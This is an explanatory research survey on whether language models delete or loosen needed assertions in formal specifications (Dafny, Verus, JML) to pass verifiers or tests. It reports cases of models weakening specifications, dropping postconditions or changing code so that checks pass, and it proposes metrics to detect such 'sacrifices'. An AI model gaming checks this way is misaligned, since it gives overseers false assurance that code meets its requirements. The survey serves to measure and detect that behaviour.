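# Do language models remove needed assertions from a specification to pass a verifier or a test suite?

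## What is a specification, and what does it mean to weaken one?

A formal specification is a statement of what a program must do, precise enough for a machine to check. Engineers have traditionally written specifications by hand, but language models now write them too, usually in a loop in which the model proposes a specification, a checking tool accepts or rejects it, and the model revises it. A revised specification can pass because it is now correct or because it now requires less of the program. Telling these cases apart requires a few definitions.

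### Preconditions, postconditions and the Hoare triple

A precondition is what must hold of the input before a program runs. A postcondition is what must hold of the result when the program ends. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, marks the first with the keyword `requires` and the second with `ensures`. A specification can have several `ensures` clauses, and "assertion" here means one such clause, which a tool can check separately. (Dafny's manuals keep the word for a check in the middle of the code.)

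Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced the notation that ties these parts together. Most authors now write it as

{P} s {Q}

and read it as: if P is true before program s starts, Q will be true when s finishes. Hoare attached a proviso, that the program does finish. Dafny goes further and also proves termination, except for loops that the programmer exempts.

Anyone who uses a program can rely only on its postcondition. Dafny's tutorial, *Getting Started with Dafny*, illustrates this with a method that computes the absolute value but whose only postcondition is that the result is at least zero. The code is correct, yet Dafny cannot prove that the absolute value of 3 is 3, because it checks each caller against the postcondition and ignores the method's body. A method that always returns 0 would satisfy the same postcondition.

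### How a verifier checks a program

A verifier tries to prove the triple for every input that the precondition admits. Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues (2025), in *MINIF2F-DAFNY*, describe how Dafny does it. Dafny first translates the program and its specification into a simpler intermediate language, Boogie. Boogie then computes the weakest precondition, wp(s, Q): the condition on the starting state that is necessary and sufficient for s to end with Q true. The triple holds if P guarantees that condition, so what remains to prove is a single formula without any program in it:

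P ⟹ wp(s, Q)

An automatic solver, typically Z3, receives the formula and looks for values that make it false. If none exist, the program is verified.

Their example is a method that returns the larger of two integers, a and b. Its body sets m to a if a ≥ b, and to b otherwise. The postconditions are that m is at least a and at least b, and that m equals a or b. To get the weakest precondition of an assignment, one substitutes the assigned value for m in the postcondition, which gives one condition per branch:

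(a ≥ b ⟹ a ≥ a ∧ a ≥ b ∧ (a = a ∨ a = b)) ∧ (a < b ⟹ b ≥ a ∧ b ≥ b ∧ (b = a ∨ b = b))

No integers make this false. If the programmer had written m := a in both branches, the second half would require a ≥ b when a < b, and the solver would find the counterexample a = 0, b = 1.

Because the verifier cannot determine how many times a loop will run, the programmer must supply a loop invariant, a fact that is true before the loop and after every pass. The verifier proves that the invariant holds on entry and that each pass preserves it. After the loop, it can use only the invariant and the fact that the loop condition is false.

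### The running example

Take a function that receives a non-empty array of integers and must return the maximum. A model might propose four assertions:

```
method Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] <= m  // A1
  ensures exists i :: 0 <= i < a.Length && a[i] == m   // A2
  ensures a[0] <= m                                    // A3
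  ensures m > 0                                        // A4
{
  m := a[0];
  var n := 1;
  while n < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= n <= a.Length
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < n ==> a[i] <= m
    invariant exists i :: 0 <= i < n && a[i] == m
  {
    if a[n] > m { m := a[n]; }
    n := n + 1;
  }
}
```

The four assertions require the result to be at least as large as every element (A1), to occur in the array (A2), to be at least as large as the first element (A3), and to be positive (A4). The last two invariants are A1 and A2 restricted to the part of the array that the loop has visited. When the loop ends, n equals the length of the array, so these invariants become A1 and A2.

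An assertion is valid if every correct implementation of the requirement satisfies it. A1, A2 and A3 are valid, but A4 is not, because the maximum of the array [-1] is -1.

A valid assertion is needed if it excludes some wrong behaviour that the other valid assertions would allow. Without A1, a program could always return the first element, since that element occurs in the array (A2) and is at least itself (A3). Without A2, a program could return the maximum plus one. So both are needed, and together they allow exactly one answer. A3 adds nothing to them, because it is A1 for i = 0. But whether A3 is needed depends on which other assertions are present. If A1 is removed, A3 becomes needed, because it excludes a program that returns the last element, which A2 alone would allow.

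Clauses like A1 and A2 appear in real verification tasks. The appendix of *DafnyPro* (2026), which describes a tool that helps models verify Dafny programs, contains a specification with the same pair, stated for the first x elements of an array. People do overlook the absence of a clause like A2. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, re-examined Dafny specifications that earlier researchers had labelled by hand. They had labelled one specification "strong", for a function that finds the largest difference between any two elements of a list, although it required only that the result be an upper bound on those differences.

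### Weakening

Postcondition Q′ is weaker than Q if Q implies Q′ and Q′ does not imply Q. Every result that satisfies Q then satisfies Q′, and at least one result satisfies Q′ but not Q. Deleting A3 from the list above does not weaken the postcondition, because the remaining clauses still imply A3.

Narrowing a precondition weakens the specification, unlike narrowing a postcondition. A postcondition binds the program only on inputs that the precondition admits, so a specification with precondition P and postcondition Q amounts to the single condition P ⟹ Q. Replacing P and Q with P′ and Q′ weakens the specification if (P ⟹ Q) implies (P′ ⟹ Q′) but not the reverse. Narrowing the precondition meets this test. Logicians call this step "strengthening the precondition", which is correct but easy to misread as strengthening the whole specification.

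Hoare's rules of consequence cover both ways of weakening a specification. A program that guarantees a postcondition Q also guarantees anything Q implies, and a program that works whenever a precondition P holds also works under any condition that implies P. So a program that met the old specification also meets the weakened one.

The table shows five ways to weaken the specification made up of A1, A2 and A3. For each one, the last column gives a witness, which is a wrong program that the weakened specification accepts.

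| Form | Change | Witness |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a clause | A2 disappears | Returns the maximum plus one |
| Loosening a clause | A1 covers every element except the last | Stops its loop one element early |
| Guarding a clause | A2 applies only if the array has length 1 | Returns the maximum plus one for longer arrays |
| Narrowing the precondition | The input must contain only positive numbers | Starts from 0 and keeps the largest value seen, so it returns 0 for [-1] |
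| Emptying the postcondition | `ensures true` replaces all clauses | Always returns 0 |

Guards deserve some suspicion because they can weaken a specification while looking like careful writing. An implication is true whenever its condition is false, so a guarded clause requires nothing in cases outside the guard. In an exercise from Dafny's tutorial, a search method must ensure that *if* the returned index is non-negative, the element there equals the key. A method whose only statement returns -1 satisfies this requirement.

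A single specification can combine these forms. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that a model wrote for a Java method that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. The precondition excludes valid inputs such as "+". The postcondition applies only to lowercase input and requires only that the result be some capital letter, so a method that turned "a" into "Q" would satisfy it. OpenJML, a verifier for Java, accepted the specification without errors.

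How often the crudest form appears depends heavily on the set-up. Of 14,936 specifications that OpenJML accepted in the experiments of Misu and colleagues, 3,395 had no postcondition at all, which amounts to `ensures true`. *Re:Form* (2025), which used reinforcement learning to train models on Dafny, reports an analysis of 115 failures, of which 60 were weak specifications, 51 could not pass the verifier, and only 4 were trivial. Both counts describe finished specifications, which can be weak without anyone having weakened them. Observing a weakening requires two versions to compare. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), researchers gave models pre- and postconditions for VeriFast, another verifier, and coded the versions the models returned as equivalent, strengthened, weakened or otherwise changed.

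### Corrections and sacrifices

In the loop, the two versions come from successive rounds, each a cycle of proposal, verdict and revision. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) built a typical loop in *Verus-SpecGym*. An agent reads a programming problem in plain English and writes a precondition and a postcondition for Verus (a verifier for Rust). It then runs a checking command, reads the errors and refines its draft until it submits. The oracle is whatever accepts or rejects the draft in such a loop.

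Oracles are either sound or test-based. A sound oracle never accepts an assertion that some permitted run of the program violates; a verifier that proves the triple for all inputs is meant to be one. A test-based oracle checks an assertion only on a finite set of runs, such as the input and output pairs of a test suite, so it can accept A4 if every array in the suite has a positive maximum. An oracle can run a verifier and still be test-based. The checking command of Agarwal and colleagues runs the Verus verifier only on sample test cases, so the agent gets test-based feedback. Some loops use both kinds of oracle. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), a draft must first pass the Dafny verifier and then fail on a set of deliberately wrong test cases.

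A rejection from a verifier is ambiguous. Dafny's tutorial lists two main causes: the specification and the code disagree, or the verifier is not clever enough to find the proof. The first cause covers two situations, since either the specification or the code may be the one at fault. The second can hit assertions that are perfectly true. *Enhancing LLM-based Specification Generation via Program Slicing and Logical Deletion* (2025) describes such a case in AutoSpec, a tool that asks a model for specifications piece by piece and checks each piece at once. The model proposed the loop invariant 0 ≤ x. It was true given that the input c was non-negative, but the tool had not yet generated that precondition, so the check failed and AutoSpec discarded the invariant. Later the verifier could not prove the postcondition, that the result equals c, because the proof needed exactly the discarded fact.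 (Here the tool did the removing, with no decision by the model.)

When a model receives a rejection, the assertion in question may be valid or invalid. A correction removes or changes an invalid assertion. A sacrifice removes or loosens a valid and needed assertion in response to a rejection.

Suppose the model submits the `Max` method with all four assertions, the verifier rejects A4, and the model deletes it. By the implication test, the deletion weakens the specification, which now allows -1 as the result for [-1]. The deletion is also a correction, because A1 and A2 already exclude every wrong answer, so removing A4 allows only right answers that it had excluded.

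Now suppose that A4 is gone and the model left out the third invariant, the one about existence. The code still returns the maximum, but the verifier rejects it because it can no longer prove A2. The model could add the invariant. If it deletes A2 instead, the method passes, but so would a method that returns the maximum plus one. Deleting A2 is therefore a sacrifice. The incorrect method is a witness that proves the specification lost something, though it doesn't measure how much.

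The two edits look the same in a log. In both, the verifier flags a line, the model removes it, and the verifier accepts the result. The requirement, "return the maximum of the array", distinguishes them, but the verifier never receives it.

The model can also weaken the specification less visibly, by keeping A4 and adding a precondition that every element be positive. All the assertions then verify, and none has been deleted. But A1 and A2 no longer constrain the program on the input [-1], where they were valid and needed.

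A model that deletes A2 has made a "sacrifice" whether it did so to get a pass or because it mistook the clause for a redundant one. These terms do not cover edits to the program itself. *DafnyPro* describes a model that had to add invariants to a loop but instead moved the loop's starting point. The specification stayed as strong as before, but the verifier checked a different program.

### Words that papers use in opposite senses

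Researchers disagree about what "sound" and "complete" mean for a specification, and the difference can reverse the meaning of a result. One task from Agarwal and colleagues is to find the leftmost position of a number in a sorted array. A postcondition that accepts any position where the number occurs is too weak, and they call it unsound. Misu and colleagues would call it incomplete, and so would Lahiri, who uses "correct (or sound)" for a postcondition that accepts the right outputs. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in the proof language Lean, uses the terms as Agarwal and colleagues do for postconditions but not for preconditions.

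| Property | Lahiri | Misu and colleagues | Agarwal and colleagues | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcondition accepts all right outputs | correct, sound | correct | complete | complete |
| Postcondition rejects wrong outputs | complete | complete | sound | sound |
| Precondition admits all valid inputs | – | correct | complete | sound |
| Precondition rejects invalid inputs | – | complete | sound | complete |

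"Sound" and "complete" have different meanings when applied to verifiers. Lahiri notes that deductive verifiers are sound but not necessarily complete, meaning that they prove nothing false but may fail to prove some things that are true.

From here on, "sound" applies only to oracles. An assertion is valid or invalid, and needed or unneeded. A specification's strength is how much wrong behaviour it excludes. Many of the papers cited below call this completeness.

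## Why would a loop that asks only for a pass favour weaker specifications?

If the program stays fixed and only the specification changes between rounds, Hoare's rules of consequence imply that weakening a postcondition never makes a true claim false, though strengthening one can. A program that violates a postcondition also violates every stronger one, so strengthening the postcondition cannot fix a rejection caused by such a violation. A model that faces this rejection and cannot change the code must weaken the specification to pass, and a loop that checks only for a pass does not penalise it for weakening more than necessary.

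The limit of this process is `ensures true`. Every state satisfies `true`, so every terminating run meets this postcondition, whatever the program computes.

In the `Max` method, A1, A2 and A3 are all true of the code, so each of the eight subsets of these clauses, including the empty one, is a true postcondition. Given the right invariants, a verifier accepts all eight, but only {A1, A2} and {A1, A2, A3} force the result to be the maximum. A pass doesn't favour the six weak subsets, but a false claim can only move the model towards them, and a pass gives it no reason to move back.

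Narrowing a precondition works the same way. The extreme case is `requires false`, which admits no input, so every program meets every postcondition under it. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that checks whether the precondition can ever hold and reports the proof as inconclusive if it cannot. A precondition that admits only arrays of positive numbers would pass this check.

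A precondition that is too wide causes trouble once someone tries to verify code. Agarwal and colleagues describe a problem in which at least n−1 of n rectangles are guaranteed to share a point. Two models left this guarantee out of the precondition, which would block any later proof because the correct answer depends on it. No such failure exposes a precondition that is too narrow, like the one in the letter-case example from Misu and colleagues.

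This depends on what the triple means. *Access Hoare Logic* (2025) studies a triple with the opposite reading, in which every run that ends in Q must have started in P. Under that reading, weakening the precondition or strengthening the postcondition keeps a valid triple valid, so `true` is the hardest postcondition to satisfy.

### What resists weakening

So far `Max` has had no callers. A verifier checks a caller using only the postcondition of the function it calls, so a weak postcondition can make the caller's proof fail while the function itself still verifies, as *Your Proof Fails?* (Petiot, Kosmatov and colleagues, 2015) points out. If a model deleted A2 from `Max`, the verifier would therefore reject any caller that needs the result to occur in the array, provided the loop verifies such a caller.

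Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) measured how much a fixed goal of this kind contributes in *Integrating Symbolic Execution with LLMs for Automated Generation of Program Specifications*. Their benchmark programs contain assertions that the generated specification must be strong enough to prove, and they hid these assertions from two tools during generation. On 51 small C programs, AutoSpec's success rate fell from 60.78% to 29.41%. The success rate of their own tool, SESpec, which derives part of the specification by executing the program on symbols instead of values, fell only from 70.83% to 64.71%. Visible assertions also show the model what the specification must prove, so the loss of rejections doesn't explain the whole drop.

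Checking a specification against a caller prevents the loss of only those assertions the caller relies on, and in small programs these may be few. The pipeline of Charalambous and colleagues checks a proposed specification first against the function's body and then against a caller. Across three models, the first check had a pass rate of 75% to 82% and the second 93% to 98%. Most failures therefore came from the check against the body, and Charalambous and colleagues report that the loop responded to these only by weakening postconditions that were too strong for the body.

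Loop invariants behave differently from postconditions, because the verifier both proves them and relies on them. For a loop that repeats S while B holds, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, state three conditions on an invariant I:

P ⟹ I  {I ∧ B} S {I}  (I ∧ ¬B) ⟹ Q

Weakening I makes the first condition easier to satisfy and the last one harder. The middle condition can become easier or harder, because I appears in both its premise and its conclusion.

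Their example shows both kinds of failure. A variable a starts at 0, and a counter j runs from 1 to m. Each pass raises or lowers a by 1, and the goal is to prove that −m ≤ a ≤ m after the loop. ChatGPT-4o proposed the invariant −(j−1) ≤ a ≤ j−1, which is true, but left out the bound j ≤ m+1. Without that bound, the verifier could establish only that j exceeds m after the loop, which puts no limit on a. When the researchers told the model that its invariants were correct but insufficient, it replaced the first one with the goal itself, −m ≤ a ≤ m. This is true on every pass and weaker than the full set of invariants, but the verifier cannot prove that a pass preserves it, because adding 1 when a already equals m would break it. The proof succeeded once the model added the missing bound.

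But weakening an invariant can make the proof fail only while the postcondition stays in place. With `ensures true`, the last condition is trivial and `true` is a sufficient invariant. Deleting A2 likewise removes the need for the invariant used to prove it.

The rule of consequence also guarantees only that a weaker specification is true, not that a verifier can prove it. Suppose `Max` also returned k, the position of the maximum. The clause `0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m` is stronger than A2 but may be easier to prove, because A2 requires the solver to find a suitable index. Replacing the stronger clause with A2 could turn a pass into a timeout. Deletion mostly avoids this risk. Frama-C, a verifier for C, proves each condition separately, as Li and colleagues note, so deleting a postcondition removes one obligation and leaves the rest unchanged. Recursive functions are an exception, because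 their own proofs may rely on the deleted postcondition. Deletion is probably the most reliable way to get a pass by weakening a specification.

### What a rejection can mean

Petiot and colleagues show how little a failed proof reveals about its cause. Their example is a C function that adds 1 to one element of an array and sets all later elements to 0. The array must start with 0, and each later element may exceed its predecessor by at most 1. They consider four mistakes an engineer might make:

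- forgetting the precondition that the input array has this form
- adding 2 instead of 1
- declaring that a loop may modify the array when it does not
- forgetting a lemma that the solver needs

In every case the proof fails at one or both of the same two places. The first two mistakes make the code and the specification disagree, the third leaves the loop's specification too weak, and the fourth prevents the solver from completing the proof.

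Similar causes can be found for `Max`:

| Cause | Example | Right response | Result of deleting the rejected clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| False assertion | A4 fails for [-1] | Delete or correct the clause | A correction |
| Wrong code | The loop stops one element early, so A1 fails | Repair the loop | The verifier accepts a faulty method |
| Missing invariant | The verifier cannot prove A2 without the third invariant | Add the invariant | The specification loses A2, although the code satisfies it |
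| Solver limit | The proof of A1 or A2 times out | Allow more time, or supply a lemma | The specification loses a true and needed clause |

Deleting the assertion produces a pass in every row but is right only in the first, and even there it would be wrong if the requirement had guaranteed positive inputs. A4 would then be valid, and the right response would be to add the missing precondition.

Finding the cause of a failed proof takes work. STADY, a tool built by Petiot and colleagues, first runs the program with its annotations as runtime checks and searches for an input that violates one. If it finds none, it replaces the code of loops and called functions with their specifications and searches again. A violation now means that one of those specifications is too weak. If both searches are complete and find nothing, the likely cause is the solver. Even this procedure cannot determine whether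 an assertion or the code is wrong, because that depends on what the program is required to do.

Some recent tools for language models also diagnose an error before they repair it. In one case from *ExVerus* (2026), Verus reported that the invariant sum[0] ≤ i did not hold before a loop. An earlier tool, AutoVerus, had failed to fix this error in 16 attempts. ExVerus generated counterexamples in which i was 0 and sum[0] was positive, then replaced the invariant with a version that excluded them. The proof of the postcondition needed something like this invariant, so deleting it would have made verification fail elsewhere.

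*SkillForge* (2026) uses one prompt for missing invariants and another for specifications that are too weak. The second is an instruction to strengthen the specification without changing the function's body. But one of its steps is to add preconditions "implied by the description". Adding preconditions weakens the specification by narrowing the inputs it covers, which is harmless only if the description does imply them.

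If a loop returns only the verifier's error message, the model has to work out for itself why the check failed. Deleting the failing assertion is the only way to get a pass without working that out. Whether models actually do this is an empirical question.

### Deletion built into the pipeline

In some pipelines, a fixed procedure removes clauses, rather than the model. *Enhancing LLM-based Specification Generation via Program Slicing and Logical Deletion* presents SLD-Spec, in which a model proposes clauses for a C function and Frama-C then checks them together. If some fail, the pipeline removes them and runs Frama-C again, until every remaining clause passes or none are left. Clauses removed at this stage are evidence about the pipeline's design, not the model's behaviour.

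A loop that deletes whatever fails verification treats every failure as a false assertion, though the cause can also be a time limit or a syntax error. SLD-Spec gives the verifier 8 seconds, and under that limit it failed in all five runs on a program whose loop has four branches. When the researchers took the clauses from one of those runs, raised the limit to 300 seconds and removed the incorrect clauses by hand, the program verified. The paper also describes a case in which AutoSpec proposed three loop variants (expressions that must decrease with every iteration) where Frama-C allows one. In each round, Frama-C flagged the earliest variant as a syntax error and AutoSpec deleted it. After two rounds, the one left was wrong.

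The benchmark programs limit how far the pipeline can weaken a specification, because they contain assertions that it may not delete. One program calls a function on 3 and 10 and asserts that the product is 30. Such an assertion fails if the pipeline deletes too much. AutoSpec, which deletes each clause as soon as it fails, verified none of 11 programs with complex control flow, while SLD-Spec verified ten. SLD-Spec first has a model check whether each clause is logically correct, and it calls the verifier only when it has clauses for the whole function. A version without the model's check verified none. Deleting clauses too early therefore leads to fewer passes when a program has fixed assertions to prove. Without those assertions, the final stage could always delete clauses until the verifier rejected none, even if that meant deleting them all.

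SESpec deletes invariants only as a last resort. It first asks the model to strengthen an invariant that holds but does not prove the goal, weaken one that fails at the start of the loop, and adjust one that an iteration does not preserve. When the rounds of revision run out, the pipeline removes the invariants that the errors point to until the rest pass, which Yang and colleagues describe as finding the "largest valid subset". This step removes only loop invariants, but SESpec computes the function's postcondition by continuing from the annotated loop, so losing an invariant can still weaken the postcondition.

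### When a weaker specification is the right one

Engineers sometimes have good reason to weaken a specification. *Weakening Goals in Logical Specifications* (Andrew, 2025) gives the example of a drone that can land in high or low wind until one of its four rotors fails. The original property is then false, but the weaker property, that the drone can land in low wind, is still true and useful to know.

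Andrew's algorithm takes a description A of the system, a desired property P_D, and a critical property P_C that sets the minimum. P_D must imply P_C. If the system guarantees P_D, nothing changes, and if it does not even guarantee P_C, the algorithm reports failure. Otherwise it searches for a property P_I in between:

P_D ⟹ P_I ⟹ P_C, where A ⟹ P_I

At each step, a solver finds a situation that the system allows but the current candidate forbids, and the algorithm adds it to the candidate as an exception. For the drone, that situation is high wind and no landing, so the resulting property is that the drone can land if the wind is low.

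A loop that requires only a pass has no critical property, P_C. If P_C for `Max` were A1 and A2, the model could drop A4 but not A2. However, someone has to supply P_C, and for `Max` it would be the specification that the model was supposed to write. Andrew's drone example sets P_C to `true`, so it does not test whether a critical property prevents this weakening. The implementation also handles only propositional logic, which has no quantifiers and so cannot express A1 for arrays of arbitrary length.

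Charalambous and colleagues make a different case for weak specifications. They study regression verification, which is proving that a new version of a function preserves the behaviour its callers rely on. In their example, a function trims a box by a fixed margin. The old version mistakenly leaves the height untrimmed, the new version trims it, and the only caller reads the width. A specification that determines the width and leaves the height open is enough for the proof if the old version satisfies it and every output it allows has the same width as the new version's output. The old version's output is then one of those allowed, so the two versions agree on the width.

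Here, a specification that is too weak causes false alarms instead of false proofs, because one that leaves the width open fails the second condition. On 272 pairs of C programs, the tool could decide 70 pairs without inferred specifications and between 102 and 106 with them, depending on the model. False alarms rose from 14 to between 38 and 40. The tool called one differing pair equivalent, though the researchers argue that the two programs are equivalent in the weaker sense they were testing.

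They also tested whether these partial specifications leave much out by having each model strengthen its own for up to five rounds. The final specification was equivalent to the original for 18 of 20 comparable functions with Claude Opus 4.8, 13 of 15 with Kimi K2.6, and 14 of 18 with Qwen3.6-27B. The evidence that little was left out is weaker than these counts suggest, because the comparison tool could not order about 40% of the round-by-round pairs, the programs average about 17 lines, and the models only tightened the kinds of clauses they had already written, so a missing clause of another kind would have stayed missing. A specification is also only enough for particular callers. If someone later adds a caller that reads the height of the box, the specification will not guarantee anything about that height.

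## How can the loss of a single assertion be measured?

Most researchers who evaluate generated specifications give each one a single score. These scores can show that a group of specifications is weak, but finding a lost assertion requires comparing two versions of the same specification and checking whether the newer version still guarantees each clause of the older one.

### Pass rates and mutants

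The simplest score is the pass rate, the share of specifications that the oracle accepts. It scores `ensures true` the same as A1 and A2 together, and it can rise because specifications get weaker. In an early example, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (*Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, 2023) asked GPT-4 to turn English descriptions of 164 Python functions into postconditions, which they ran as assertions on a test suite. When the prompt asked for a simple postcondition covering one aspect of the function, the share that held on every test rose from 63% to 77%. But on average, the postconditions that held excluded only 52% of a set of wrong programs, down from 85%.

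These wrong programs are mutants. GPT-3.5 wrote 200 programs for each description, and 200 more with an instruction to include an error. Endres and colleagues kept the programs that failed at least one test, and only one of any group that failed the same tests. This left a median of 55 mutants per problem. The strength of a postcondition φ is the share of mutants that it exposes:

strength(φ) = |{c ∈ M : φ(i, c(i)) is false for some i ∈ T}| / |M|

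Here M is the set of mutants, T is the set of test inputs, and c(i) is the output of mutant c on input i. The result depends on the choice of mutants. When Endres and colleagues counted only the mistakes that GPT-3.5 had made unprompted, the 52% fell to 40%.

They also sorted 900 postconditions by type. Almost half contained a check of the result's type. These checks were the weakest kind and exposed 27% of the mutants on average, while equations for all or part of the result exposed 89%. The number of clauses a model deletes is therefore a poor measure of how much it weakens the specification.

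A Python assertion has to run, which rules out many of the quantified statements that Dafny allows. Lahiri avoided this problem by testing specifications symbolically. He replaced the body of a method with assignments that fix one input i and one output o, then asked Dafny to prove

{true} x := i; y := o {φ(x, y)}

The proof should succeed with the right output and fail with a mutated one, such as a number that is slightly off. The strength of φ is the share of mutated outputs for which the proof fails. This measure requires wrong outputs but no wrong programs, and Lahiri used up to five mutated outputs per test. In his data, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a method that returns the elements two arrays share. The specification required every returned element to occur in both arrays but did not require the method to return every shared element. In a test where the arrays shared 4 and 5, Dafny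 accepted the incomplete results [4] and [5], and the specification scored 0.6. The specification mentioned earlier that only puts an upper bound on the largest difference has the same flaw as `Max` with A1 but without A2.

A small set of mutated outputs can easily miss a lost clause. Suppose a test calls `Max` on [2, 5], and the mutated outputs are 4 and 6. Neither number occurs in the array, so A2 alone rejects both and scores 1.0, the same as A1 and A2 together, even though A2 alone would also allow the wrong result 2.

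### FormalBench's completeness rate

Le-Cong, Le and Murray (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?*, introduced FormalBench, a benchmark of 700 Java programs for which a model must write specifications. OpenJML checks each specification against its program. To measure strength, a mutation tool makes small changes to the program, and OpenJML checks the same specification against every altered version. For a specification g and a reference program r with mutants P(r), the completeness rate is

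CR(g, r) = |{p ∈ P(r) : V(g, p) ≠ ok}| / |P(r)|

where V(g, p) is the verifier's verdict on mutant p. On 20 specifications that annotators had labelled by hand, the rate averaged 0.91 for the complete ones and 0.77 for the incomplete ones. A specification can thus lack something important and still score above three quarters.

The completeness rate is defined only for specifications that OpenJML accepts for the original program, so the averages for two models cover different programs. CodeLlama-34B had a completeness rate of 100% and a pass rate of 0.1%, which is about one program in 700. When the researchers added examples to the prompt, its pass rate rose to 5.3% and its completeness rate fell to 60.3%. Almost all of the specifications in the later average belong to programs for which the model previously had no accepted specification, so the fall doesn't show that the model weakened anything.

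The same restriction limits what FormalBench can show about revision. Le-Cong and colleagues gave models error-specific prompts for repairing rejected specifications, which raised the pass rate from 16% to 20%. They report that repair preserved completeness, but a rejected specification has no completeness rate, so no one can compare a repaired specification with the version that failed. Average completeness could stay level even if some repairs deleted needed clauses.

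The condition V(g, p) ≠ ok causes a further problem because it counts a timeout on a mutant as a detection. Misu and colleagues computed the rate for the letter-case method described earlier, whose specification allows "a" to become "Q". That specification scored 0.36, an exact one 0.94, and an empty one 0.09. An empty postcondition cannot reject any output, so the 0.09 must come from mutants that failed to verify for some other reason. They then sampled 100 specifications, and the rate was defined for 55 of them. Only 27% of the detections came from a postcondition that rejected the mutant. Timeouts accounted for 32%, and other verification failures in the altered code for 40%.

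The rate still works well for ranking specifications, though it doesn't identify which clause is missing or wrong. On those 55, it correlated more closely with human ratings of completeness (0.72) than Misu and colleagues' own measure did (0.45).

### Spec-Harness

Misu and colleagues designed Spec-Harness, a set of measures that adapts Lahiri's method to Java and also scores preconditions. An earlier version of their paper, titled *VeriAct*, used a lower threshold and different experiments. The results below come from the October 2026 version.

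Let T be a set of tests (i, o) with right outputs, and let M be the same inputs paired with mutated outputs o′. Spec-Harness scores a postcondition φ by

PostCorr(φ) = |{(i, o) ∈ T : φ(i, o) holds}| / |T|

PostComp(φ) = |{(i, o′) ∈ M : φ(i, o′) fails}| / |M|

PreCorr is the share of valid inputs that a precondition admits, and PreComp is the share of invalid inputs that it rejects. Every verdict requires a proof, and checks that the verifier cannot decide do not count.

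The postcondition `ensures true` scores 1 on PostCorr and 0 on PostComp. In the letter-case specification, the loose postcondition lowers PostComp and the narrow precondition lowers PreCorr.

Misu and colleagues scored 14,934 specifications that had passed OpenJML. Of these, 65.2% scored at least 0.75 on PostCorr, 40.1% did on PostComp, and 35.6% did on both. About a quarter (25.7%) scored zero on every measure because they had no postcondition or the model had changed the code. In the most extreme set-up, a model passed the verifier on 38.5% of the FormalBench programs by returning every one of them without annotations.

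Houdini, a tool from before language models that starts with clauses from templates and removes those the verifier refutes, had the highest pass rate. It passed on 94% of the programs in one benchmark and 67% in the other, but it reached 0.75 on both postcondition measures for only 2% and 0% of the programs, respectively. A verifier never refutes a precondition, so Houdini keeps preconditions that contradict each other. In 90.7% of its accepted specifications with a postcondition, the precondition rejected every valid input, which is close to `requires false`.

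The researchers also tried to improve the prompts with GEPA, an optimiser that rewrites a prompt in response to verification results and error messages. GEPA improved weak prompts, but no optimised prompt had a higher pass rate than the best hand-written one. The earlier version of the paper listed specifications from optimised prompts among the incorrect or incomplete ones. The October version gives no Spec-Harness scores for them, so it doesn't show whether optimising a prompt for passes makes the specifications weaker.

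Their last experiment is the closest to the loop described above. Three coding agents wrote specifications, each with up to ten tool calls per task. In one condition they could call only the verifier, and in the other they could also request their Spec-Harness scores. Misu and colleagues then scored the final specifications on tests the agents had not seen. A specification counts as adequate in the table if it passed the verifier and scored at least 0.75 on both postcondition measures.

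| Agent | Benchmark | Passed: verifier only → with scores | Adequate: verifier only → with scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | SpecGenBench | 86% → 74% | 52% → 62% |
| Codex | SpecGenBench | 88% → 88% | 60% → 75% |
| VeriAct | SpecGenBench | 90% → 88% | 57% → 63% |
| Claude Code | FormalBench sample | 68% → 45% | 23% → 28% |
| Codex | FormalBench sample | 74% → 69% | 25% → 41% |
| VeriAct | FormalBench sample | 87% → 68% | 25% → 28% |

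The gains in adequacy were statistically significant for Codex on both benchmarks and for Claude Code on SpecGenBench. In five of the six comparisons the pass rate fell while the share of adequate specifications rose. The researchers attribute this to stronger postconditions being harder to verify within ten calls. In 37 tasks, Claude Code submitted a specification that met the target for strength but failed the verifier. So agents that saw only the verifier's verdict submitted weaker specifications than they were able to write. But the experiment compares final specifications, so it doesn't show whether the agents deleted the missing clauses or never wrote them.

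### A record for each assertion

A whole-specification score cannot show whether a needed assertion was lost, even if it is computed after every round. If a revision drops one needed clause and adds another, the score may stay the same. The score can also fall when the model makes a correction. For example, suppose a draft contains only A1 and A4 and is tested on the input [-1] with the mutated output 0. A4 rejects this output and A1 accepts it, so deleting the invalid clause A4 lowers the measured strength.

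The techniques above can be combined into a finer measure that follows each assertion from round to round, though this is not an established metric. It needs a reference specification, with precondition P* and postcondition Q*, that captures the requirement exactly. For `Max`, P* is that the array is not empty, and Q* is the conjunction of A1 and A2.

1. **Split each draft into clauses.** Dafny treats several `ensures` clauses as a conjunction, so `ensures X && Y` counts as two clauses. This step matters in practice, because a third of the postconditions that Endres and colleagues labelled joined several separate properties.

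2. **After each rejection, check which clauses survive.** Suppose the rejected draft had precondition P and contained clause A, and the revised draft has precondition P′ and postcondition Q′. Clause A survives if the following holds for every input and result:

   P* ∧ (P′ ⟹ Q′) ⟹ (P ⟹ A)

A solver searches for a legal input and a result that the old clause ruled out but the new specification allows.

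3. **Label each clause as valid or invalid.** Clause A is valid if the reference implies it, that is, if P* ∧ Q* ⟹ (P ⟹ A).

4. **Label each valid clause as needed or unneeded.** It is needed if there is a mutant that violates it, on a legal input that P admits, and satisfies every other valid clause of the draft. The solver can search for such a mutant directly, without relying on a fixed list.

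5. **Count the sacrifices.** A sacrifice is a valid and needed clause that fails to survive the revision after a rejection.

The sacrifice rate is then

sacrifice rate = (valid and needed clauses lost after a rejection) / (valid and needed clauses in rejected drafts)

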